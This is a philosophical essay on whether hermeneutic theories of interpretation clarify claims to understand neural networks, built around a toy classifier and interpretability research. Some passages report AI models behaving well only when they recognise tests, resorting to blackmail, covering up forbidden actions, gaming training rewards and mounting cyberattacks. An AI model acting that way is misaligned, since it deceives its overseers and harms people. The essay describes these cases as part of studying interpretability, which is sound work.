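# What hermeneutic theories of interpretation say about claims to understand neural networks

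## What interpretability researchers claim, and what hermeneutics studies

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, so researchers have no design to consult and study the network after training. They report that some part of it detects cats, or that some pattern inside it tracks whether a conversation is a test, and they often add that they now understand a piece of the network.

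Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, first of texts and later of human action and understanding in general. Its theorists have argued for at least two centuries about when someone who interprets something has understood it. Interpretability researchers face a version of the same problem when they ask what makes an account of a network's mechanism an understanding of it rather than a restatement of the same facts.

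### A network small enough to read

Suppose a network takes a picture and sorts it into cat, dog or car. In its middle sit two neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit of a network, which computes a single number from its inputs. The number that comes out on a given picture is the neuron's activation, and researchers use the same word for the whole list of such numbers, here a pair (n₁, n₂). The last step of the network turns the pair into three scores, and the highest score decides the output:

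cat = n₁ − n₂  dog = n₂ − n₁  car = n₁ + n₂ − 4

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Dog score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Dog face | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The network is invented, but real networks have neurons like neuron 1. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the most famous example from early work on image models responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

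A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims the network represents. Sometimes a feature has its own neuron, but more often it corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. In the toy network, that space is a plane. Cat faces lie along one axis, dog faces along the other, and car fronts along the diagonal, so two neurons represent three features. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. This works as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together. If the toy network is given a picture of a cat and a dog side by side, both neurons go to 4 and it wrongly outputs "car".

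A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to undo the overlap. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For the toy network, a good dictionary would have the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (4, 4) can then be written as four times the car entry, or as four times the cat entry plus four times the dog entry. Training penalises the use of many entries, so the autoencoder gives "car". This is the wrong description of the picture with the cat and the dog, but a fair description of the network, because the network can't distinguish that picture from one of a car.

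The two neurons, the three scores and the connections between them form a circuit, which is a set of connected components that, on someone's account, carries out one identifiable computation. Researchers test such an account by intervening: they deliberately change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. Suppose someone has looked only at pet pictures and concluded that neuron 1 means "cat" and neuron 2 means "dog". On that account, raising neuron 2 to 4 while the network processes a cat picture should produce a tie between cat and dog. The output is instead "car", which refutes the reading even though it fitted every pet picture anyone had looked at.

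### Four strengths of claim

Take the sentence "neuron 1 is a cat neuron". A researcher could mean at least four things by it, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is about response, namely that neuron 1's activation rises when the picture shows a cat face. Anyone can check this by running pictures through the network. The claim is true no matter how many other things also activate the neuron.

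A claim that a label fits is already riskier, because it is also a claim about what the neuron does not respond to. "Cat face" is a bad label for neuron 1, but a researcher can discover this only by looking at pictures that were not chosen for containing cats.

A researcher can also describe the neuron's causal role, meaning what it contributes to the output. In the toy network, this role can be stated exactly. Neuron 1 raises the cat and car scores equally and lowers the dog score by the same amount. Interventions support claims of this sort. The role is clear even though no ordinary word names it, so a researcher can know what a component does without having a good label for it.

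The strongest claim is that someone understands the network. The description above doesn't amount to understanding even two neurons, because it leaves out how neuron 1 gets from a grid of pixels to the number 4. More facts of the same kind might not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have every weight of a network and can compute every activation to arbitrary precision. That is more than a physicist or biologist ever gets, yet the networks remain hard to understand.

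The same paper gives a finer test for the middle of this range. It takes over from Jacqueline Harding three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property well enough for a probe, a small classifier trained on them, to read it off.
- Use: if an intervention removes the information, the network does worse at its task.
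- Misrepresentation: copying the pattern into the processing of an input that lacks the property makes the network predictably treat that input as having it.

In the toy network, the pair (4, 0) meets all three conditions for "cat face". Copying it into the processing of a dog picture changes the output to "cat". Copying only neuron 1's value of 4 makes the pair (4, 4) and the output "car", so neuron 1 alone fits the label less well. The information condition supports a claim about what a component responds to. The other two support a claim about its causal role and also test the label. None of the three comes close to supporting a claim to understand the network.

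A 2025 case shows how far apart the claims can be in practice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested the alignment of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by looking for harmful or unsanctioned behaviour. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

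So the direction had a useful causal role. It is less certain that "awareness of being evaluated" is the right label for it, because several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that the successful one did. The vector could also in principle have carried some misaligned content of its own and so produced the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Nanda and colleagues do not think this happened, but they list it as something to check. They write that the researchers had only a highly incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the network, and they count that in the method's favour because it worked anyway.

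### Which explanations count as mechanistic

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most careful one, which requires an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself. Strictly speaking, a language model only returns probabilities for the next piece of text. A chatbot is a larger system that combines the model with software for choosing words, using tools and so on. Someone who explains a chatbot's behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out is explaining the system rather than the model. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really there in the network, unlike a convenient idealisation, which may help a person predict behaviour although nothing in the network corresponds to it.

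Causal-mechanistic explanations go step by step from input to output without gaps. That rules out explanations by correlation (ice-cream sales are associated with the temperature), by purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood"), or by a general law alone. An explanation is falsifiable, in the usual sense from the philosophy of science, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "Neuron 1 responds to cat faces and nothing else" is falsifiable, and the neuron's response to the car pictures falsifies it.

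The four conditions depend on a notion of faithfulness, the degree to which an account matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An account is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the real ones. For example, the rule "output *car* for a car front, and also for a cat together with a dog" reproduces the toy network's odd behaviour exactly, but nothing in the rule corresponds to the diagonal that produces that behaviour.

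All this settles what kind of explanation belongs to the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the question of what makes one such explanation better than another to later work. They also acknowledge that the field depends on an assumption they do not argue for, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, the principle holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems.

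Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a looser definition. "Mechanistic" means that the work uses a model's internals, and "interpretability" means that it aims to understand or explain behaviour. By this standard, the steering of Sonnet 4.5 was not interpretability, because the researchers used the internals for control. Nanda and colleagues also classify it as control. This distinction is useful because successful control is easy to mistake for understanding.

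### How the ambition stands

Mechanistic interpretability researchers originally aimed to make the strongest claim to understand neural networks. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared their field's work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. testingthewaters (2026) quotes this comparison in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* when reviewing the field's original motives. Two prominent teams have since moved away from the original goal.

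Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Its focus had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability: problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with measurable progress. One stated reason is disappointment. Nanda and colleagues had hoped for more from the ambitious programme, their own part of it included, and near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach to them. They name several obstacles:

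- Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Networks exhibit self-repair, which keeps causal interventions from giving clean information.
- Modern models work through long stretches of generated text and calls to outside tools, so the algorithm to explain is much larger than a single pass through the network.

The other main reason is that newer models show behaviour worth investigating now, such as recognising tests or gaming their training rewards. Partial understanding has already helped with some of it.

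The team changed its mind largely because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few dictionary entries. Accuracy improved, but the researchers could not tell what a lower but still non-zero error meant for understanding the network. They learned more from tasks with an independent standard of success. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on dictionary entries would perform better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

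Nanda and colleagues therefore insist on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who do not know the goal, try to find it. A proxy task can also be as simple as predicting what a particular intervention will do. Nanda and colleagues treat a correct prediction as evidence of real understanding. They regard ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't call for an end to it. They tentatively suggest that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in the networks' behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics on which researchers have made little progress. If that is right, a researcher could correctly explain why a model did a particular thing and still be far from understanding the model.

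Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

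Lindsey first gives reasons from outside the laboratory's old agenda. Safety staff need to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it occurs. What a model writes may become a poorer guide to what it is doing, because more of the work now happens outside the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also done things that call for investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" (Lindsey's quotation marks) when it acted.

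Some researchers have become more hopeful over the same period. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) disputes that individual neurons are as unreadable as the field had assumed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes models trained at Anthropic to translate activations into ordinary text. Researchers who have given up on complete accounts and those who are newly hopeful both still need to say what an account must do to count as understanding. If anything, a team that settles for partial understanding needs the answer more, because it has to know which part it has.

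### The questions hermeneutics has asked

Johann Conrad Dannhauer introduced the Latin word *hermeneutica* in a 1630 textbook, according to Mantzavinos's entry *Hermeneutics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dannhauer wanted a general method for telling the true meaning of any text from a false one. The modern discussion usually starts with the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834). He asked how a reader can avoid misunderstanding an author, given that the parts of a work and the whole can each be understood only through the other, a mutual dependence called the hermeneutic circle.

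Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought that the study of history and culture has its own method, which he called understanding (*Verstehen*), as opposed to the explanation (*Erklären*) that natural scientists give. John Stuart Mill had wanted one method for all the sciences.

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger shifted the focus of hermeneutics from texts to human existence. He asked what human existence must be like if people interpret their world before they adopt any method for doing so. His student Hans-Georg Gadamer applied this idea to texts in *Truth and Method* (1960), asking how readers can understand them when they cannot step outside their own time and its prejudices. Gadamer answered that prejudices, in the sense of prior judgements, make understanding possible, although some of them mislead.

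Several of Gadamer's contemporaries thought he was giving up on correctness. Emilio Betti, an Italian jurist, asked which rules an interpreter must follow to recover the meaning in the object without adding his own. The American critic E. D. Hirsch asked in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) how anyone can show that one reading is more probable than another, and he made the author's intended meaning the standard. Paul Ricoeur, writing in France at about the same time, asked whether Dilthey's opposition between explanation and understanding was necessary, or whether a structural explanation of a text could be a stage in understanding it.

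The quarrel between Dilthey and Mill rests on what Mantzavinos calls the method-object argument, that a method has to suit the kind of thing it studies. By his definition, hermeneutics deals with meaningful human actions and their products, above all texts. A trained network is hard to classify under this definition. People built the training procedure and wrote much of the text that language models learn from, but nobody composed the weights to communicate something.

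### Existing work on hermeneutics and AI

Philosophers have already applied hermeneutics to AI, mostly to discuss its outputs and how people use it. Rémy Demichelis's essay *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (2024) is typical and discusses whether machines can interpret and how people deal with them. Later work, up to 2026, has also focused mostly on outputs and use. Little of this literature deals with activations, circuits or interventions, so it doesn't directly help answer whether a researcher who has traced a circuit understands it.

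Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to hermeneutics when they argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and combine by simple addition, even if they believe the tool lets the network's own concepts emerge without human theory. This resembles Gadamer's view of interpretation. But to support the claim that all observation depends on theory, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Thomas Kuhn, Pierre Duhem and Karl Popper, who were writing about the natural sciences, where the objects of study are not usually thought to have meaning.

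## Whether a neural network has a meaning to interpret

Hermeneutic theorists developed their ideas by studying scripture, statutes, poems and the actions of historical people, all of which came from someone who meant something by them. If nothing inside a neural network means anything, hermeneutic standards may not apply to its activations, and "interpretability" is a slightly misleading name for an ordinary empirical science.

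### From the object to the method

A geologist who explains a landslide looks for its causes, usually with the help of general laws. A historian reading a minister's letter of resignation may also care about causes, but first wants to know what the minister was expressing. Dilthey thought these were two kinds of knowledge. Unlike a landslide, the letter is the outward expression of a mental life, and the historian can work back to that life because the historian has one too.

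According to Mantzavinos, Dilthey and Mill both accept that a mere reflex isn't a human action, but they disagree about whether an action must have a meaning. Dilthey held that it must, and that actions therefore differ in kind from natural events.

To justify a separate method, Dilthey also needed the method-object argument, which holds that a method must fit its object. If this argument rules out applying the methods of physics to history, it also rules out applying *Verstehen* to anything that has no meaning. People who study networks would then have to decide what sort of thing a network is before choosing how to study it, even though whether a network represents anything is one of the questions they hope the study will answer.

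Wilhelm Windelband, a neo-Kantian philosopher who also defended the humanities, instead distinguished history from the natural sciences in 1894 by the inquirer's interest. Natural scientists look for laws, and historians look for the truth about singular past events. Interpretability research includes both interests. Researchers who ask why one model gave one strange answer have a historian's interest, while those who ask how networks in general store features have a natural scientist's. We can't tell from either interest whether the network has a meaning.

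### The objection

A sceptic can turn Dilthey's division into a short argument against applying hermeneutics to networks:

1. People can interpret only what has a meaning.
2. Meaning comes from an author, or from some other agent who means something.
3. Weights produced by training have no author, and the network is not an agent.
4. So researchers can explain a network but cannot interpret it.

Critics have mostly aimed arguments of this kind at the text that language models write. For example, *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (Bunz, 2026) draws on literary and philosophical theories of language to argue that early transformer-based models calculate meaning in a way that has a fundamentally different place in our world, even where the results look alike. The objection seems, if anything, stronger against activations, because a list of numbers doesn't even look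 like language.

The first premise is true only in some senses of "interpret". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpreting an AI system as explaining what it is doing in terms a human can understand. People interpret X-rays and seismographs in that sense, so the premise is false. The sceptic needs a narrower sense, in which to interpret something is to find out what it means. In that sense, the premise is true more or less by definition.

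The narrower sense of meaning still applies to many claims interpretability researchers make. "Neuron 1 raises the car score" is only a causal claim, but "This direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge" also attributes content to the direction, which might instead represent bridges in general, or nothing. So if the objection succeeds, it undermines claims about what parts of a network represent, but not claims about their causal roles.

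### Whether meaning needs an author

Ricoeur argued in *Interpretation Theory* (1976) that writing separates what a text means from what its author meant. A letter's author is no longer there to answer questions, the situation in which it made sense has passed, and anyone who can read can read it. A reader can therefore analyse the text's structure without reconstructing the author's psychology, and build on that analysis to understand the text.

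Ricoeur held that a text escapes its author's control, but he also warned against treating it as though nobody had written it. For him, a text remains something that someone said to someone about something. Trained weights never had an author, so his view bears less directly on them than on the human writing in a model's training data.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in "Against Theory" (1982) that meaning and intention cannot separate even that far. *Against Theory, now with bots!*, an essay defending them, recounts their thought experiment. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza as it recedes. Knapp and Michaels allow the walker only two kinds of explanation. Either an agent capable of intentions made the marks, such as the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost,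 or natural processes such as erosion did. In the second case, the marks merely resemble words, and there is no poem to interpret.

Toril Moi, a literary theorist, objects that the walker recognises the words at once and could hardly choose to see them as mere marks. Her objection is fair for poems, but it doesn't apply to activations, which no one recognises as words.

The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue in *Robotica* (2018) that the receiver supplies the meaning, and that American free-speech law should therefore protect computer output whether or not anyone intended it. If the person reading an activation gives it its meaning, an interpretability researcher can no longer say that a label is wrong about the network, only that it is useful or useless to that person.

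A better reply to Knapp and Michaels is that the choice between an intending agent and an accident leaves out training. A training procedure has no intentions, but its results aren't accidental. It adjusts weights to reduce error, so an internal state that tracks car fronts may exist because tracking them improved the output. A network that has learned to recognise cars will probably recognise the next one, whereas the wave's first stanza gives the walker no reason to expect a second, which is why the second is so startling.

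Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges at a particular angle, and neuroscientists say that these neurons represent such edges. On one family of theories that Chalmers describes, they do so partly because their responses already correlated with such edges in the environment where the animal's ancestors evolved. The visual system has no author, and its neurons don't intend to communicate anything.

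Knapp and Michaels could rightly answer that this is a different sense of "meaning", since what a speaker means by a sentence differs from what an internal state represents. But the second premise is plausible only for what a speaker means, while a researcher's label for an internal state requires only that the state represent something. The objection therefore depends on confusing the two senses. Knapp and Michaels themselves left the case of machines more open than the objection does. They wrote that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions", and they took that to be an empirical question.

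### Whether trained weights represent anything

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept half of the third premise, since they stress that nobody designed the network's solution to its task. But they propose the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which is that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from regularities in the world. One can record a pendulum's swing by storing an equation and the starting conditions instead of a long list of positions. They call whatever makes such compression possible "structure". Training data come from the world and inherit some of its structure. A network that performs well on new data must have learned part of this structure, and in doing so it has formed internal structure of its own. They call the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of this internal structure its "ur-explanation".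 An explanatorily faithful account has to match the ur-explanation, which gives the researcher something to be right or wrong about.

Structure alone doesn't make something meaningful. A pendulum's motion is structured, but no one thinks the pendulum represents its own swing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a version of the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make strikingly accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about data they have never processed, so by the same reasoning their internal states probably correspond to things in the world.

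They then apply the same argument to the researcher's own account. Suppose it accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations meet Harding's three conditions of information, use and misrepresentation. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if the account were not at least close to the ur-explanation.

The argument is persuasive only for the cases a network handles correctly. The toy network from the previous section correctly sorts every car and every animal that appears alone, which is a reason to think that its two neurons carry information about cats, dogs and cars. But the network has no concept of a car that excludes a cat sitting next to a dog, and its success in the other cases is no reason to think it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. A network's success therefore shows that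 some of its states track something, but researchers still have to find out what they track.

Chalmers advocates propositional interpretability, the project of explaining an AI system by its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or suspecting that something is so. This requires more than knowing which concepts are active, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also requires knowing whether the system has the proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers challenges researchers to develop "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. An entry might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to a certain queen move winning.

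Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which cover anything that plays roughly the part of a belief or a goal, so he doesn't need to show that the system has a mind. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. This answers the third premise easily, since the standard for being an agent is so low. But such contents are far from what Dilthey had in mind, because no one can work back from a thermostat's setting to an inner life that it expresses.

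The experiments are more persuasive than the thermostat example. Kenneth Li and colleagues, whose 2023 work Chalmers discusses, trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained probes to read the board position from its activations, such as whether there was a black piece on the square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece on e4, the network made moves better suited to a white piece there. The activations carried the information and the network used it, so "black piece on e4" is a well-supported label.

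Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a middle layer of GPT-J, an open language model, so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called ...", it did not produce the tower's name. A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. The edit clearly changed something, but describing it as "the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" overstates the change.

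### Starting from scratch

Philosophers have asked what an interpreter would need to find out what someone believes and means, starting with no knowledge of either. Donald Davidson named this problem radical interpretation in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later. Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his beliefs, desires or language. The task is to start from the physical facts and "solve for the rest".

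Davidson lets the interpreter use much less, only Karl's behaviour and its surroundings. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), Davidson's interpreter takes truth as basic, forms hypotheses about what the speaker's sentences mean, and tests them against the objects and events that make the sentences true. The hypotheses must also show how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts.

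If Karl utters a sentence the interpreter doesn't know while it is raining, it may mean that it is raining, but only if Karl has noticed the rain and is being sincere. The interpreter therefore has to work out what Karl believes and what his words mean at the same time. To get started, the interpreter follows the principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent. Davidson considered this unavoidable, because an interpreter who finds nothing but error and contradiction has probably failed to understand the speaker. Richard Grandy preferred a "principle of humanity", under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as our own are.

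To apply Davidson's method to a network, an interpreter would need the network's outputs and a world that the interpreter shares with it. Othello provides both, since anyone can see the board. A model trained only on text is harder to interpret this way, because it receives sentences about rain but has no contact with rain itself. Davidson's method also doesn't use activations, so on his terms a researcher could trace every circuit in a model without getting closer to knowing what it means by its outputs.

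Lewis's version of radical interpretation suits mechanistic interpretability much better. Chalmers adapts it into "computational interpretation", which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl, his imagined subject, was not a real-life task, because nobody could have all the facts about Karl's brain. Researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network, but they lack a theory for deriving contents from them.

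Chalmers finds that most existing attempts at such a theory determine what a state represents by information, use or both, which are the first two of Harding's conditions. These two conditions can give different answers. His example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. Text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge activate it strongly, but other bridges can activate it too. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. One might call it a feature for bridges of a certain kind based on information alone, but based on use it is a feature for one bridge. If Quine is right that no evidence could decide between some rival translations, such disagreements may be permanent.

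Many philosophers accept Putnam's argument that what a person means by "water" depends on which liquid is in that person's surroundings. If the same holds for networks, a complete list of weights and activations would still leave some meanings undetermined. Chalmers suggests that researchers add facts about the environment when they have them. Otherwise, they can settle for content that depends only on the inside of the system, such as "the clear liquid around here".

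The principle of charity is a riskier guide for interpreting networks than for interpreting Karl. The most charitable label for the toy network's activation (4, 4) is "car front, or cat next to dog", because under that label the network is never mistaken. Choosing a label this way hides the network's real error with the cat and dog, and it conflicts with Harding's misrepresentation condition.

In 1757 the German philosopher Georg Friedrich Meier gave interpreters a more cautious rule, which was to assume the best of whoever produced a sign until the opposite is shown. Mantzavinos thinks that such principles seem indispensable only because they have worked so often. But they have worked for interpreting people, and networks fail in ways people don't, so the presumption in favour of networks ought to be weaker.

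### One method for every science

Mill and his successors would have found much of this unnecessary. In their view, human actions are part of the same natural order as everything else, so they can be studied by the same method, and a claim about what something means is a hypothesis to test like any other. To say that a direction in a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge is then to predict when it will activate and what will happen if someone amplifies it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are close to this position. They compare interpretability researchers to naturalists studying a complex system, although they call the field a "strange science" because its objects are both artificial and mathematical.

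The monists are right about testing, since every good reason given above for assigning a content to an activation came from an experiment. But researchers may still need contents. Chalmers considers the suggestion that the algorithm alone would predict everything a system does, and he grants that it may often predict better. But people might be unable to follow such an explanation, and it might miss generalisations and leave out why the system acted as it did. Someone who thinks, as Mill did, that science has a single method can accept all this, because scientists can use the same method to study things that represent other things and things that don't. The sceptic overlooks this possibility in the last step of the argument by treating explaining and interpreting as alternatives.

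In *Why Is There No Hermeneutics of Natural Sciences?*, the Hungarian philosopher György Markus (1987) gives another reason for doubting that science needs hermeneutics. His reason concerns how scientists read each other, not whether nature has a meaning. Students of philosophy and history spend years learning to read difficult texts, while physics students learn theories, mathematics and laboratory techniques and are then expected to find physics papers clear. Manuals teach them to write such papers, but none teach them to read them. On the whole this works, and natural scientists settle most disputes fairly quickly and seldom complain, as philosophers constantly do, that their opponents have misunderstood them.

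Markus attributes this success to the way modern science is organised. In the version of his essay in *Culture, Science, Society*, Markus (2011) describes papers with an impersonal author, addressed only to specialists who could in principle have written them. These readers share practical skills that no paper spells out, so they can tell from a brief description of a method what the experimenter did. Patrick Heelan (1989) disputes Markus's conclusion in *Yes! There Is a Hermeneutics of Natural Science*. He accepts that one can study how scientists communicate, which he calls a "weak" hermeneutics, but he also defends a "strong", philosophical hermeneutics of natural science.

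Interpretability only partly meets Markus's conditions. Researchers can share code and repeat one another's interventions exactly, which most laboratories can't do. But they don't agree on what "mechanistic" means, and a word such as "represents" can refer to a correlation in one paper and a tested causal role in another. By Markus's standard, then, researchers may still have to learn how to read each other's work.

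### If activations have causes and no meaning

If the sceptic is right that the contents researchers assign to activations are only a convenient shorthand for causes and effects, several hermeneutic ideas would have nothing to apply to. Hirsch's standard for a correct reading is the author's intended meaning, which requires an author. Betti's rules for recovering the meaning in an object only apply if the object has one. Interpreters using the principle of charity would have no beliefs to make sense of, although it might still be reasonable to expect that training has left useful structure in the weights.

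If a neural network has no meaning in Dilthey's sense, Gadamer's claim about prior judgements would still hold, because it concerns the person who interprets. A radiologist also brings expectations to an X-ray, which has no meaning in that sense either. Part of the hermeneutic circle would hold as well. Whether raising neuron 1 makes the toy network output "car" depends on the value of neuron 2, so a researcher has to know about the whole to describe the part. But Markus reports Karl-Otto Apel's warning that philosophers introduced the circle to deal with communication between two parties who both mean something, and that those who use it for the relation between theory and observation overlook that problem. Here only the researcher would mean something, so what remains of the circle is a point about evidence that holds in any science.

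Even if a direction in a model means nothing, the researchers' words for it would still need interpreting in the full sense. Somebody chose the English phrase "awareness of being evaluated" for one such direction, and readers can misunderstand that phrase.

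## The difference between understanding and redescription

A researcher who names a direction "awareness of being evaluated" has given an English name to a list of numbers. The name may explain why the model behaved so well in its tests, or it may only relabel whatever made it behave well. Molière mocked the second possibility in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate for a medical degree delights his examiners by explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

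### Redescription and its neighbours

A redescription restates a system's states or behaviour in other terms without adding any grasp of why the system behaves as it does. Suppose someone already has a record of what the system did. A new account is a redescription for them if it doesn't help them correctly answer any further question about why the system did this or what would have made it do something else. For example, if someone already knows that opium causes sleep, telling them that it has a "dormitive virtue" doesn't help them work out whether boiling it would spoil the effect.

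A redescription can still be true and useful, as a good translation of a witness statement is. It is also easy to confuse with other things. The toy network from the first section outputs "car" for a picture of a cat next to a dog, and people could say several things about that:

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | (4, 4) is the "car" activation. |
| Redescription | The network mistook the two animals for a car. |
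| Prediction | The network will output "car" for the next picture of a cat next to a dog. |
| Explanation | The cat raises neuron 1 and the dog raises neuron 2. The two cancel out in the cat and dog scores but add up in the car score. |

A label names a part, which may or may not help explain anything. A prediction can be right even if nobody knows why. Sailors, for example, used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. An explanation is an account of what the behaviour depends on and how. It can exist without anyone having read it, whereas understanding has to be somebody's. A person who understands the toy network can work out things that aren't in the explanation. For instance, they can see that no change to the three score formulas could correct the mistake without also spoiling the answer for car fronts, because the picture the network gets wrong and a car front produce the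 same pair of numbers.

### Proposed marks of understanding

Philosophers of science have proposed several criteria for recognising understanding, one of which is Daniel Wilkenfeld's criterion of compression. In "Understanding as Compression" (2019), he argues, roughly, that people understand a thing better when they can generate more useful information about it from a short, accurate representation. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite him when they say that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities.

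A zip file of a network's weights is a compression that nobody understands, but Wilkenfeld can answer that understanding requires a person to be able to generate the information themselves. The Titius–Bode rule is a harder case for him. Adding 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then dividing by 10, gives the approximate distances of the planets from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1. Eighteenth-century astronomers could do this in their heads. The rule also fitted Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, which were discovered later. But it didn't explain why the planets are where they are, and Neptune didn't fit.

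Another mark of understanding is the ability to answer "what if" questions, which James Woodward made central to his theory of causal explanation. Experiments that intervene on networks take a similar approach. However, anyone who has a network's weights can answer any such question about it by changing the input or an activation and running it again, without understanding the answer.

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of this is that they recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules sees at once that heating a closed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. But a false theory can be intelligible too. Eighteenth-century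 chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and they could readily explain that a candle under a glass goes out because the air can't absorb any more of it. De Regt accepts that such theories gave understanding. People who need to know whether a model is safe need a stricter standard, because a false account may fail in just the case they care about.

New cases expose a false account only if they differ from the old ones in the right respect, though success on new cases may impress people most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof and convinced a commission of experts. The theory that Hans could do arithmetic predicted his answers to new sums correctly. But Hans failed when Oskar Pfungst had people ask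 him questions whose answers they didn't know, because he had been responding to the questioners' posture.

Mechanistic interpretability promises a grasp of how a network's parts produce the whole. Hilary Putnam described a square peg that won't go through a round hole. Someone with endless patience could calculate the path of every molecule in the peg and the board and derive that the peg gets stuck. They might still miss that the peg is rigid and too wide at the corners, which is also why any other rigid peg of that shape would get stuck. Similarly, a researcher with every activation of a language model could trace how it produces an output and might still miss why it produces that output.

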